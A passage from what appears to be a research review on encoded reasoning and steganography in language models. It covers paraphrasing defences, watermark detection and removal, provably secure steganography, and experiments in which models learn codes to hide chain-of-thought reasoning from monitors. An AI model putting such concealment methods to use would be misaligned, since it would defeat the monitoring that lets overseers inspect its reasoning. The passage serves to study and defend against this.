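A visible cipher may still be useful to a model if no one checks its reasoning, provided the model can reason in the cipher. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tested this with ROT-13. None of the openly available models it tried could reason coherently in ROT-13 when prompted to. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model (a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1 output) to write its chain of thought in ROT-13 and its answer in English. On simple multi-step questions, the trained model usually got the intermediate steps right, identifying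 the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7% of the time.

Fine-tuning can thus teach a model to reason in a cipher that prompting alone doesn't elicit. Besides the illegible text, an auditor can look for clues in the model's internal activity. The researchers did this with the "logit lens", a technique that converts the activity at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word fragment.

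Short ciphers are harder to spot. A paraphraser could mistake a six-character string in plain English for a password, a product code or an invented acronym, all of which it should normally keep. Such strings were among the codes that best survived paraphrasing in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments.

### Set phrases in a chain of thought

In the study by Roger and Greenblatt, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned eighteen bland openings that worked as set phrases, like the prearranged sentences of wartime spies. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant that the relevant election was in 1972. A choice among eighteen openings can carry up to 4.2 bits, although the model ultimately only had to decide whether the user was liberal or conservative.

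Roger and Greenblatt designed the code themselves and taught it with 2,000 examples. Even so, in two of six training runs the model never learned to use it accurately. The 80% agreement with users' views is an average over all six runs. The experiment showed that a model could use a hidden intermediate step when taught to, but not that it would invent one.

At the time, models showed no sign of encoding their reasoning on the tasks where a chain of thought helped most, so Roger and Greenblatt had no natural example to test a defence on. Instead, they built hidden channels by hand and measured how much information got through a paraphraser.

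### How the 2023 experiments worked

Each trial started with a question and a random string of bits. An encoder, usually GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo with special instructions, answered the question and hid the bits in its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits from the paraphrase. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, both before and after paraphrasing, by how often it preferred them to a reference answer. This check was necessary because a paraphraser could remove every hidden bit by returning no text, and an encoder could hide many bits in gibberish.

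The questions were 256 general requests from AlpacaEval and 254 mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT. Many of the AlpacaEval requests were open-ended, which left the encoder a lot of freedom. For the mathematics problems, the judge considered only the quality of the written reasoning, since a final answer is easy to copy.

Roger and Greenblatt tried six codes. In one, the model opened by claiming to be a chatbot of a certain age, between 0 and 63 years, which encoded 6 bits. In another, it opened with one of sixteen sentences, such as "Great question! Here's what I found", which encoded 4 bits. In a third, the model had to work a given six-character string, worth 30 bits, into its answer, and it mostly presented the string as an acronym or a name. In a variant, the model could first use a private scratchpad to plan its own hiding method. The remaining two codes were adapted from watermarks.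 They needed access to the model's word probabilities, so they used Llama 2.

There were also two kinds of paraphrasing. In the plain version, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. In the context-aware version, it was also given the question and had to keep only what was relevant to it. A context-aware paraphrase can therefore drop the chatbot's supposed age, which a faithful plain paraphrase has to preserve.

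### Turning success rates into bits

To compare codes of different lengths, Roger and Greenblatt converted the decoder's success rate into capacity. On their assumption that a message either survives whole or is completely scrambled, if the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it in a fraction f of cases, the capacity per answer is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

Suppose the message has 4 bits, as with the sixteen openings, and the decoder gets it right half the time. Decoding starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and leaves 1 bit about whether the decoder was right. In the half of cases where it was wrong, the other fifteen messages are equally likely, which adds ½ × log₂ 15 ≈ 1.95 bits. The capacity is therefore 4 − 1 − 1.95 ≈ 1.05 bits, well below the 2 bits one might expect from recovering a four-bit message half the time. If the decoder guesses at random and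 is right one time in sixteen, the formula correctly gives zero.

Roger and Greenblatt checked the all-or-nothing assumption with two other estimates. One treated each bit as a separate channel, and the other counted how many bits had flipped. Their conclusions did not depend on which estimate they used.

However, an average can hide very uneven leakage. By the same formula, a 30-bit code has a capacity of about 2 bits per answer if only 8% of answers deliver it intact and most deliver nothing.

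### What paraphrasing removed

Without a paraphraser, several of the codes carried multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering quality. Paraphrasing nearly always reduced capacity to less than 2 bits per answer. Only the acronym and scratchpad codes got more than 1 bit through, and they also lowered answer quality the most. Average answer length ranged from about 750 to 1,300 characters, so 2 bits in one of the shorter answers is roughly the study's headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

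How much paraphrasing reduced quality depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the scores of ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 answers by 8%. On the mathematics problems, the loss was very small compared with the difference between the two models. Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to work well where a strong model mainly contributes a clear idea that a weaker one can restate, as in planning or mathematics, and to do more harm where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

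A context-aware paraphraser sees the question, so it could ignore GPT-4's reasoning and answer the question itself. One of the study's examples looks a little like this. The original answer to a question about playing cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20, and the paraphrase gave the correct product, 1/208. The comparison with regenerated reasoning is evidence against this, and Roger and Greenblatt added three more baselines that kept only GPT-4's final answer. They removed the reasoning, replaced it with the same stock text every time, or gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the final answer as a hint for writing new reasoning. Context-aware paraphrasing scored higher than all of these, so it must have preserved something useful from GPT-4's reasoning.

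At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output as a defence added about 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a long chain of thought of perhaps 100 kilobytes could carry 300 hidden bits, enough for ten of the six-character strings or the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions. If the system paraphrased the reasoning one kilobyte at a time, each piece could pass only about 3 hidden bits to the rest. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this limit would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless".

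That is plausible for a model that needs to hide a long calculation and look up many intermediate results. It is less reassuring if the hidden message is short, because 300 bits are plenty for a password or a brief instruction. Schroeder de Witt's argument about well-chosen single bits also applies at any of these rates.

More than 3 bits per kilobyte can survive rewriting. In the 2026 experiment with colours hidden in sentences from *The Three-Body Problem*, about 14 bits per kilobyte did. That experiment used different texts, a different code and a different rewriter, but at that rate a 100-kilobyte text could carry about 1,400 bits.

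### Conditions behind the result

Roger and Greenblatt reasoned that a developer would finish training the main model first and could then train a paraphraser against whatever codes the model used. They therefore excluded codes that exploited a fixable weakness of the paraphraser, such as answers containing instructions that stopped it from paraphrasing. But they did not train such a paraphraser, and their result may not hold for a model that keeps learning after the paraphraser stops changing.

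The headline figure also assumes that someone penalizes odd-looking text. The acronym code shows why this assumption is needed. If a hidden string is hard to spot, the decoder will sometimes find it when the paraphraser doesn't. Suppose each spots an n-bit string with probability q, independently of the other. Then only the decoder finds it with probability q(1 − q), so roughly nq(1 − q) bits get through per answer. For a 30-bit string with q = 1/2, that is 7.5 bits.

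In a separate test, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked and penalized those above a threshold. This ruled out the most blatant acronyms. They then gave the encoder the same check, so it sent an ordinary answer whenever its coded one looked suspicious. The acronym code still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was both encoder and paraphraser, so the paraphraser was not the weaker model.

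In two of the successful examples, the model offered "6JUSHQ" when asked for a password and named a town "NNOLMH" in a story. Neither string looked suspicious, and the paraphraser correctly kept both because the password and the place name were part of what the answers said. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing answers that are hard to paraphrase, such as those that illustrate an idea with an unusual example instead of the standard one. The writing model would then have to choose standard forms itself, which would make its answers somewhat less original.

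The strength of the codes is the hardest condition to judge. Roger and Greenblatt argue that their codes may have been stronger than any a model could manage alone, because the codes could rely on arbitrary programs, shared secrets and many hours of human effort, in which case their figure overestimates the danger. But they also call the codes "quite simple" and accept that an advanced model with long training might exploit irregularities of language that people would never think of. They did not fine-tune any model to encode as much information as possible.

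One of their examples suggests how much hidden information could survive paraphrasing. The original answer lists ten benefits of exercise. The context-aware paraphrase rewords each of them and drops the opening "Of course!", but it keeps all ten in the same order. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so a sender free to use any of them could hide up to 21.8 bits in the list. None of the six codes used the order of items. Sorting the list alphabetically would remove that channel, provided the order didn't matter to the reader.

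## Signals spread across word choices with a secret key

A sender with a secret key can spread a signal over hundreds of ordinary word choices, each of which the model might have made anyway. This signal is much fainter than a set phrase or an invisible character, which a filter can find at one place in the text. Only someone with the key can add up the evidence from these choices. Most measurements of such signals come from research on watermarks, which mark a text as the work of a particular model, but the same statistics apply to hidden messages.

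### Red and green words

The best-known design is described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and scores every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one. The watermark feeds the previous token into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The watermark then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. A token that is green after one token may be red after another, so the text as a whole doesn't favour any particular words.

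Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by e² ≈ 7.4. If the two were equally likely before, the green word now has an 88% chance. But if the red word had a 99% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", its chance only falls to 93%. The watermark therefore mostly affects word choices where more than one word is likely.

To look for the mark, a detector needs the rule for making the lists but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, G of them green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the test statistic is

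z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. In one example, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the text had 36 tokens. An unmarked text of that length would contain about 9 green tokens, but the marked text contained 28. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 36) ≈ 2.6, so z is about 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this result occurring by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

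In a test on 200-token texts with half the vocabulary green, the marked texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, where chance would give 100. A threshold of z = 4, which should flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000, caught 98.4% of the marked ones. Most of the marked texts it missed were predictable passages, typically copies or near-copies of human writing that the model had memorized.

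The threshold determines how much a positive result proves. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would expect about 100 false accusations at a false alarm rate of 1%, but fewer than one at z = 4. Real false alarm rates can be higher. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name will look marked unless the detector counts the pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also says the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than the theory predicts. A negative result proves little, since the text may be too short or predictable, or someone may have rewritten it.

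An auditor without the key can sometimes notice the bias too. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production model, tests for it by giving the model the same uncertain word choice after many combinations of earlier text and immediate context. Under a watermark, some immediate contexts make a word less likely whatever came earlier, while others never do. The test works only if the choice is uncertain, and some natural preferences look just like a watermark.

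### Messages that leave the distribution unchanged

A message can be hidden without biasing the text. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines a method as secure if no efficient test can tell its output from ordinary text. In one of the paper's constructions, the sender first encrypts the message so that its bits look random. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each possible continuation of the text, and the sender draws ordinary continuations until one is assigned the next bit of the encrypted message. Pandey and colleagues' sender did much the same with its sixteen drafts.

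Suppose four words are equally likely, and the function assigns 0 to two of them and 1 to the other two. The sender picks at random between the two that match the next bit. Since that bit is as random as a coin flip, each word still has a 25% chance of appearing.

Cachin had proposed a stricter standard in 1998, measuring security by the relative entropy between ordinary text and text with a hidden message. If this is zero, the two have exactly the same distribution, and no statistical test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) showed how to meet this standard when some words are more likely than others.

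For example, a model might write "loan" with a probability of 75% and "credit" with a probability of 25%. If the next encrypted bit is 0, the sender always writes "loan". If it is 1, the sender writes each word half the time. Because 0 and 1 are equally likely, "loan" still appears 75% of the time. A receiver who sees "credit" knows that the bit was 1, while one who sees "loan" knows only that 0 is twice as likely as 1. Each word conveys about 0.31 bits on average, and the receiver can combine information from many words.

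Mathematicians call this way of pairing two distributions a coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that every perfectly secure method uses one, and that the couplings with the lowest joint entropy carry the most information. When they sent 80-bit messages in text from the language model GPT-2, the distribution differed from the model's normal output by no more than rounding error. With their settings, fewer than one bit in a million came out wrong. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) argues that the method still makes some errors and is too slow for practical use with a full vocabulary.

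The sender must know the exact probability of every possible next word. A program that controls a model's sampling has these probabilities. The model itself doesn't normally control the random draw that picks its words, so compromised software around a model is a more direct threat with these methods than the model is.

### Why undetectable messages are fragile

A hidden message can be undetectable and still easy to destroy, so Hopper and colleagues define secrecy and robustness separately. They point out that a warden who is allowed to replace each message sent with a fresh draw from the same distribution can destroy any hidden information.

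Hopper and colleagues' robust methods therefore assume a warden who can make only limited changes. In the simplest version, the prisoners secretly agree on two innocent texts, one for 0 and one for 1, and the receiver works out which of them the altered text could have come from. This works as long as the permitted changes are unlikely to make one text pass for an altered version of the other. Hopper and colleagues describe the general construction as apparently impractical and offer it as proof that robust steganography is possible.

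Exact methods based on language models are usually much more fragile. To decode a word, the receiver must calculate how likely the model was to write it, given all the words before it. If a paraphraser changes one early word, the later probabilities change too, and the receiver starts to decode the message incorrectly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the text arrives unaltered and acknowledge that this is unrealistic in some settings. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in an earlier system called Meteor, where replacing a few words with synonyms can make the message unrecoverable.

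In a red-and-green watermark, each list depends only on the token before it, so changing one token can affect only its own colour and that of the next token. Suppose a 1,000-token text is entirely green, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and an opponent who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. At most 400 tokens turn red, and the remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of about 6.3, well above the threshold.

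### Paraphrasing and the length of the text

A full paraphrase changes far more than a fifth of the words, but it rarely removes every trace. It tends to reuse names, long words and short phrases, whose tokens keep their original colours. If this leaves the number of green tokens at γT(1 + ε), where ε is the relative excess over chance, the length needed to reach a given z is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²).

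The table applies this formula to a watermark with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a threshold of z = 4.

| Green share after paraphrasing | Relative excess ε | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 48 |
| 37.5% | 0.5 | 192 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| 27.5% | 0.1 | 4,800 |
| 26% | 0.04 | 30,000 |
| 25% | 0 | No length is enough |

Halving the excess quadruples the length needed for detection. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula and tested the watermark against paraphrasers of the time. It reported AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. After GPT-3.5 or a specialized paraphrasing model rewrote the texts, it stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. GPT-3.5 also shortened the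 texts, sometimes by more than half, which made detection harder.

People removed more of the signal than either model did. Fourteen graduate students rewrote marked passages, trying to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and the best performers could win a $100 gift certificate. The detector could still identify their paraphrases after about 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

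More recent measurements show how little a detector can reveal about one short text. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested 200-token passages at a nominal 1% false alarm rate. After one paraphrase by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the detector flagged 25% of texts with a red-and-green mark and 32% of those with the paper's own mark. After three successive paraphrases, the figures were 12% and 17%. A rewriter that had the detector's secrets and could choose the best of eight versions reduced them to 0% and 3%.

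Three ordinary paraphrases made most individual texts look unmarked, but they did not close the channel. A detector would still flag about 12 in 100 paraphrased texts that had been given the red-and-green mark, compared with one in 100 unmarked texts. Someone who ran the detector on the whole collection could therefore tell that it contained marked texts.

How well a watermark survives paraphrasing also depends on the signal it uses. *SAMark* (2026) compared its own watermark, which is tied to meaning, with ten others. Under extreme paraphrasing, its own stayed detectable while most of the others did not.

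### The impossibility theorem

Each further rewrite weakens whatever watermark remains. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that a rewriter with realistic computing power can erase any watermark through repeated random edits, without making the text noticeably worse, if it has two abilities. The first is judging whether a new text answers the prompt at least as well as the original. The second is making random edits that have some chance of preserving quality and that can lead, in enough steps, from any good answer to any other.

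The rewriter makes a random edit, keeps it if the text is still good enough, and otherwise tries again. Repeating this takes the text on a random walk through the set of good answers, and the result depends less and less on the starting point, as with shuffling cards. Because the edits don't depend on the secret key, after enough of them the text is no more likely to carry the mark than text written without the mark.

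Some good texts will match the key by accident, and the detector's false alarm rate, ε_pos, limits how many. The rewriter therefore succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist),

where ε_dist measures how far the walk still is from being completely mixed. With a false alarm rate of 10% and a long walk, this is about 90%. The simplest formal version of the theorem guarantees only half as much, because it assumes that the walk mixes well only among texts of at least roughly median quality.

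The 64 possible texts described earlier, with eight equally good examples and three pairs of synonyms, can serve as a small model of this walk. If each step picks one of the four choices at random and redraws it, a given choice has a 0.3% chance of never being redrawn in 20 steps. The chance that at least one of the four is never redrawn is about 1.3%. Once all four have been redrawn, the text no longer depends on the original selection, including the choice of example. An ideal paraphraser would have kept the example, but the walk only has to preserve quality, not meaning, so it may produce a different essay that deserves the same grade.

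Zhang and colleagues tried to remove three watermarks from 200-token news passages written by Llama-2-7B. A weaker model proposed replacements for short stretches of text, and other models rejected those that lowered the quality. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a red-and-green watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant built to withstand edits, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for one that preserves the model's normal distribution. GPT-4 preferred the original texts by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The quality check was essential, because when the weaker model wrote passages by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the originals in all 40 comparisons.

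These scores are below the usual 5% threshold of 1.645, but unmarked texts would average zero. If 100 edited texts averaged 1.6 and their scores were independent, their combined z would be about 16. The researchers stopped once the average result was no longer significant, and they expected longer walks to remove more of the signal. The theorem's guarantee applies to a walk that has mixed, and it is hard to know how many steps that takes for real text.

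### When the assumptions fail

If a question has only one acceptable answer in one acceptable format, the rewriter can't change anything, but the sender can't embed a watermark either because there are no choices to make. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a watermark needs a large set of good answers to choose from, and that when such a set exists, a rewriter can usually get from one good answer to another through small edits.

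Computer code could be an exception. Renaming a variable in one place breaks a program, even though renaming it everywhere would be harmless. If every path between two good programs passes through broken ones, a walk that accepts only good texts can't get from one to the other unless a single edit can make all the changes.

The judge can also let errors build up if it can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Zhang and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as models improve, since checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. Like a paraphraser, the judge and the editing model must be independent of the code. A judge that happened to rate marked text higher would preserve the mark. The accepted text can also reveal a little about the original's quality, because the walk accepts only texts that are at least as good.

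### From watermarks to hidden messages

The random walk argument applies to a message of any length. If the final text no longer depends on the original, it contains neither a watermark nor a password. A defender can therefore approach the effect of a fresh draw by re-sampling the text repeatedly while a judge maintains its quality. But this also discards whatever the judge doesn't score. A rewritten chain of thought might still reach the right answer but no longer show how the model got there.

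A defender who has to keep the meaning can't use the whole walk, so the theorem no longer guarantees success. Perry and colleagues study this more limited defender. One of their methods gives each bit of a message its own watermark key, and the mark's presence means 1 and its absence means 0. In tests on 12 texts with three-bit messages, recovery held up until paraphrasing affected more than 5% of the text, then fell quickly. This fits Roger and Greenblatt's results, in which codes adapted from watermarks got no more than 1 bit per answer past a paraphraser.

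A hidden message is harder to protect from paraphrasing than a watermark because it carries more bits. A watermark only has to be detected as present or absent, and the whole text can contribute to that one decision. Suppose that after paraphrasing, 27.5% of tokens are green, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Detecting one mark at z = 4 then takes 4,800 tokens, and detecting 100 separate marks, each in its own stretch of text, would take 480,000. A receiver that expects a message could accept less certainty about each bit and rely on error correction, which would shorten the text considerably, but the length would still grow with the number of bits.

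A 100-kilobyte chain of thought has roughly 25,000 tokens, enough for five such marks. Five marks are too few to encode a password but more than enough to encode one well-chosen bit.

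## Codes that models learn for themselves

Ciphers, lookalike letters and watermarks follow written rules, but a private code has none to consult. It can arise when training rewards a result, penalizes stating openly what leads to it, and leaves the wording free. The bank's two models were trained under these conditions when they settled on "earns" and "makes".

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, created the same pressure inside a single model's chain of thought. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The basic score was

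r = r_task − p_CoT,

where r_task rewards a correct answer and p_CoT is a penalty for banned strings in the chain of thought.

In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. Using a banned word such as "Heads" n times reduced the score by 1 − e^(−0.075n). A model that named the coin's side nine times and answered correctly would lose 0.49 points and keep 0.51. If it wrote irrelevant text and guessed, it would average 0.55. If it tracked the coin without using banned words, it would keep the full point. Very short responses lost 2 points, which discouraged the model from leaving its chain of thought empty.

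A model can also stop using banned words without replacing them with a code. It may not need the reasoning, or it may do the calculation internally and write only filler. Skaf and colleagues therefore call reasoning steganographic only if the monitor can't detect it and the model depends on the particular words it has written. A rewriter can change those words but can't alter a calculation the model does internally.

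### How models replaced banned words

Skaf and colleagues first banned the asterisk while Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, learned to multiply numbers such as 234 and 789. The model wrote "times" instead. When they banned seven strings, including "times" and "prod", it used a centred dot. After they banned about 70 synonyms and symbols, it switched to another Unicode character that looks almost identical to the asterisk. A human reader would have understood that all these substitutes meant multiplication, but the string filter missed them.

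The coin puzzle had no such obvious synonyms. It gives the starting side and then, for each flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before. When "Heads", "Tails" and their abbreviations were banned, the model wrote "R" for heads and "L" for tails in one successful run. In other runs it settled on "S" and "D", or "P" and "D".

The researchers checked that the model used these letters by writing the beginning of its reasoning for it. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they supplied only "Flip 1:". It fell to 56% when they always added "R" and to 55% when they always added "L". A fixed letter is wrong in about half the puzzles, and the model usually carried the mistake through to its answer. If it had been tracking the coin internally, a wrong letter should have made little difference.

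Even after extensive tuning, only one of three runs with the final settings found a code within six hours. The model learned faster when its prompt supplied codewords or when the researchers mixed ready-made coded solutions into its training. Skaf and colleagues take these results as weak evidence that current models have difficulty finding such a code by trial and error.

In a third task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed. It lost points for using certain names in its reasoning. It began to use those names less often, and at first its answers got worse. The answers recovered as the model began to use substitutes for the names, including nicknames, initials, lower-case spellings and generic nouns. It soon did the same with names that had not appeared in training, so it had learned a general habit as well as particular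 replacements.

It is less clear how much the model relied on these substitutes. The test with supplied letters covered only the coin puzzle, and the model could answer many of the story questions before training. Some of the substitutes look more like confusion than code, as when the model treated "Sharon" in the question as a typing error for "Samuel". The prompt also influenced how the model wrote names, which began to appear in lower case when early versions required lower-case answers.

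Skaf and colleagues didn't test these codes against a paraphraser. A paraphraser that restated the calculations in its own notation would remove the odd multiplication signs, but it would probably keep "R", "L" or a character's initials because they look like labels that should be preserved. Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser kept an odd-looking password and place name for the same reason.

Codes can form between models too. Schulz and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues (2024) in which hidden messages emerged from reinforcement learning against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues cite the same work as an example of codes that withstand paraphrasing. A code may also start out public and become private. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which a model wrote loan summaries. The model first relied on tone, which any capable reader could pick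 up, and moved to a private code only after much more training.

### Why hidden reasoning is harder to learn than hidden messages

Passing on a hidden bit is simpler than hiding a calculation. Schulz and colleagues measured the difference by asking models to answer one question openly while hiding the steps of another calculation in the answer. They compared this with two easier skills, hiding numbers from the prompt and calculating in an illegible code without trying to disguise the code.

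The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. The model had to track a state with two possible values over five steps and record each step in the formatting of its solution to a mathematics problem. It learned to calculate in undisguised code almost immediately, and to hide values it was given within about a hundred training steps. Its accuracy at hidden reasoning was only 69% after 760 training steps, against 50% for guessing. It got the first value right but was close to chance from the third onward. The researchers suspect that it worked out the first steps internally and only wrote down the results.

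In that experiment, the researchers supplied the code. In another, the model designed its own code, and a fresh copy of the model that knew the design tried to decode the text. Similarly, the model soon learned to send values it was given but barely beat chance when it also had to calculate them.

Models trained on worked examples don't have to discover a code for themselves. Six models were trained this way to hide a running sum. Three reached 95% accuracy, but they needed 2.7 to 20 times as many training steps as they had needed to hide given numbers. The other three didn't reach it within the limits of the experiment. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has too much to do at once, because it must decode its last value, calculate the next, encode it and continue an unrelated text, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

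Models did much better when the visible task was a knapsack problem. The model must choose items for a bag with a weight limit, so it tries several combinations and keeps the best. Its choice of which combinations to try is largely arbitrary, so it can encode a number by including or omitting the first few items. GPT-5.5 learned to do this from instructions and examples alone. It tracked a hidden state with two possible values over 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version within about twenty reinforcement learning steps.

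A larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, learned to use the knapsack code described in its prompt even when training rewarded only the final answer. By step 30, both its final answers and its encoding were fully accurate. The smaller model stayed at chance under the same conditions.

The researchers changed one value in the record to check whether successful models used what they had hidden. After the first three or four steps, no model recovered the true sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track.

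For rewriting, the difference between these codes matters more than their average difficulty. A canonicalizer could remove the formatting codes, which were hard for the models to use for reasoning. The knapsack code, which they learned easily, lies in the combinations the model lists as tried. A faithful paraphraser would keep those because they are part of the answer. To close the channel, a rewriter would have to replace them with a standard search, or delete them and report only the best combination.

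Schulz and colleagues point out that records of AI agents' work are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in code. A program could rename the variables by a fixed rule, but many of the other choices have no standard form.

The researchers regard their results as an estimate of what models can learn when deliberately taught, not of how often such codes arise by accident. The estimate is weak even as an upper limit, because the strongest training methods were used only on small and mid-sized models, while the most capable models received only instructions and examples. In the knapsack tests, only the more capable models succeeded.

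### Adding the rewriter before or after the code forms

Suppose the bank's first model can signal birthplace either by its choice of verb or by the order of two facts. A paraphraser chooses the verb at random but keeps the order of the facts nine times out of ten. Without the paraphraser, both codes work perfectly, so training doesn't favor either one. If the models learn the verb code and the bank adds the paraphraser later, the receiver can no longer infer birthplace from the verb.

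If the paraphraser is there from the start of training, a code based on the verb never earns a reward, while one based on order lets the receiver get the message right 90% of the time, so training will favour order. This happens even if the models have no information about the paraphraser, because training rewards the texts that get a message through.

The receiver can adapt as well, by learning which new words the paraphraser consistently substitutes for the old ones.

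The limit for an ideal rewriter still holds, no matter when the rewriter is added. The models can only move the message into features that the rewriter keeps, either because it is imperfect or because those features are part of the meaning.

A rewriter can also slow down the formation of a code that it can't prevent. Suppose that, early in training, the first model happens to write "earns" for 60% of applicants born abroad and 40% of the others. A receiver that relies on this verb will be right 60% of the time. If a paraphraser flips four verbs in ten, the receiver's accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and its advantage over guessing shrinks from ten percentage points to two. As with a faint watermark, distinguishing a signal from chance with a fifth of the advantage takes about 25 times as many examples. Models already have trouble finding codes by trial and error, so the delay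 could be long enough to matter, but it doesn't guarantee that the code won't form.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives arguments for and against paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training. If the reasoning drifts into a form that the paraphraser can't rewrite accurately, the paraphraser may garble it. The model's answers then get worse, and training pushes it back toward text that can be paraphrased accurately. But the model may instead learn a code that survives paraphrasing. One remedy is to train without a paraphraser and add one only once the model is in use. If a code still forms in training, the developer could train with one paraphraser and switch to a very different one afterwards, in the hope that the code depends on how the first one rewrites text.

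Switching paraphrasers would help against a code that exploits one model's favourite synonyms. It would help much less against the knapsack code, because two faithful paraphrasers would both keep the combinations. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting disrupted an established code between AI agents, but that codes still formed when the rewriting was present from the start.

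A developer may also be able to remove the pressure that creates the code. Skaf and colleagues advise against penalizing what a model writes in its chain of thought, since the model may keep the behaviour and hide the reasoning. They worry that even a seemingly harmless penalty, such as one for swearing, could teach the model a habit of concealment that carries over to more serious matters. In their experiment with names, the habit spread to new names but not to a new kind of subject.

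### A rewriter trained to expose a code

Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser against a particular code instead of relying on a general-purpose paraphraser. They used the coin puzzle but supplied the codewords that the model learned to reason with. Even then, they had to reward variety to make the model use both "Sun" and "East" for heads, and both "Moon" and "West" for tails. The model then sometimes wrote only codewords and stopped reasoning, so they added a penalty for using too many.

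The normalized steganographic gap was 0.92 for a reader that knew none of the codewords and 0.29 for one that knew only "Sun" and "Moon", which left two words unknown. Two words were also unknown when the text used only "Sun" and "Moon" and the reader knew neither, but the gap was then 0.70, so the number of unknown words did not predict the gap well. A reader that already knows one word for each side can probably work out the others from lines such as "Same side → West".

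The rewriter was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model from which the researchers had trained the coin-puzzle models. Its instructions warned that the text might contain codewords, but not which ones or what they meant. After each rewrite, the receiver and an uninformed sentinel both tried to solve the puzzle. Apart from a penalty for wrong formatting, the rewriter's reward was

r = −[(e_R − d_R) − (e_S − d_S)] − max(0, b_R − e_R).

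Each variable is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. e_R and e_S are for the receiver's and sentinel's answers with the rewritten text, d_R and d_S are for their answers without any text, and b_R is for the receiver's answer with the original text. The first part of the formula rewards a smaller gap, and the second penalizes the rewriter when the receiver gets a question wrong that it got right with the original text.

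The table shows the reward for a puzzle that neither model can solve without the text, but that the receiver solved with the original.

| Effect of the rewrite | Receiver | Sentinel | Reward for the gap | Penalty for a lost answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the code | Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Deletes the information | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Translates the code | Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

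Deleting the information therefore brings the same penalty as leaving the code in place, and translating the code brings none. A rewrite that helped the sentinel but misled the receiver would also have a total penalty of 0, but such a rewrite is unlikely when both can read plain English.

Anwar and colleagues compared this rewriter with one they had trained only to preserve the receiver's answers and the format, and with two other paraphrasers they hadn't trained to reduce the gap.

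| Rewriting | Receiver's gain from the text (percentage points) | Sentinel's gain (percentage points) | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
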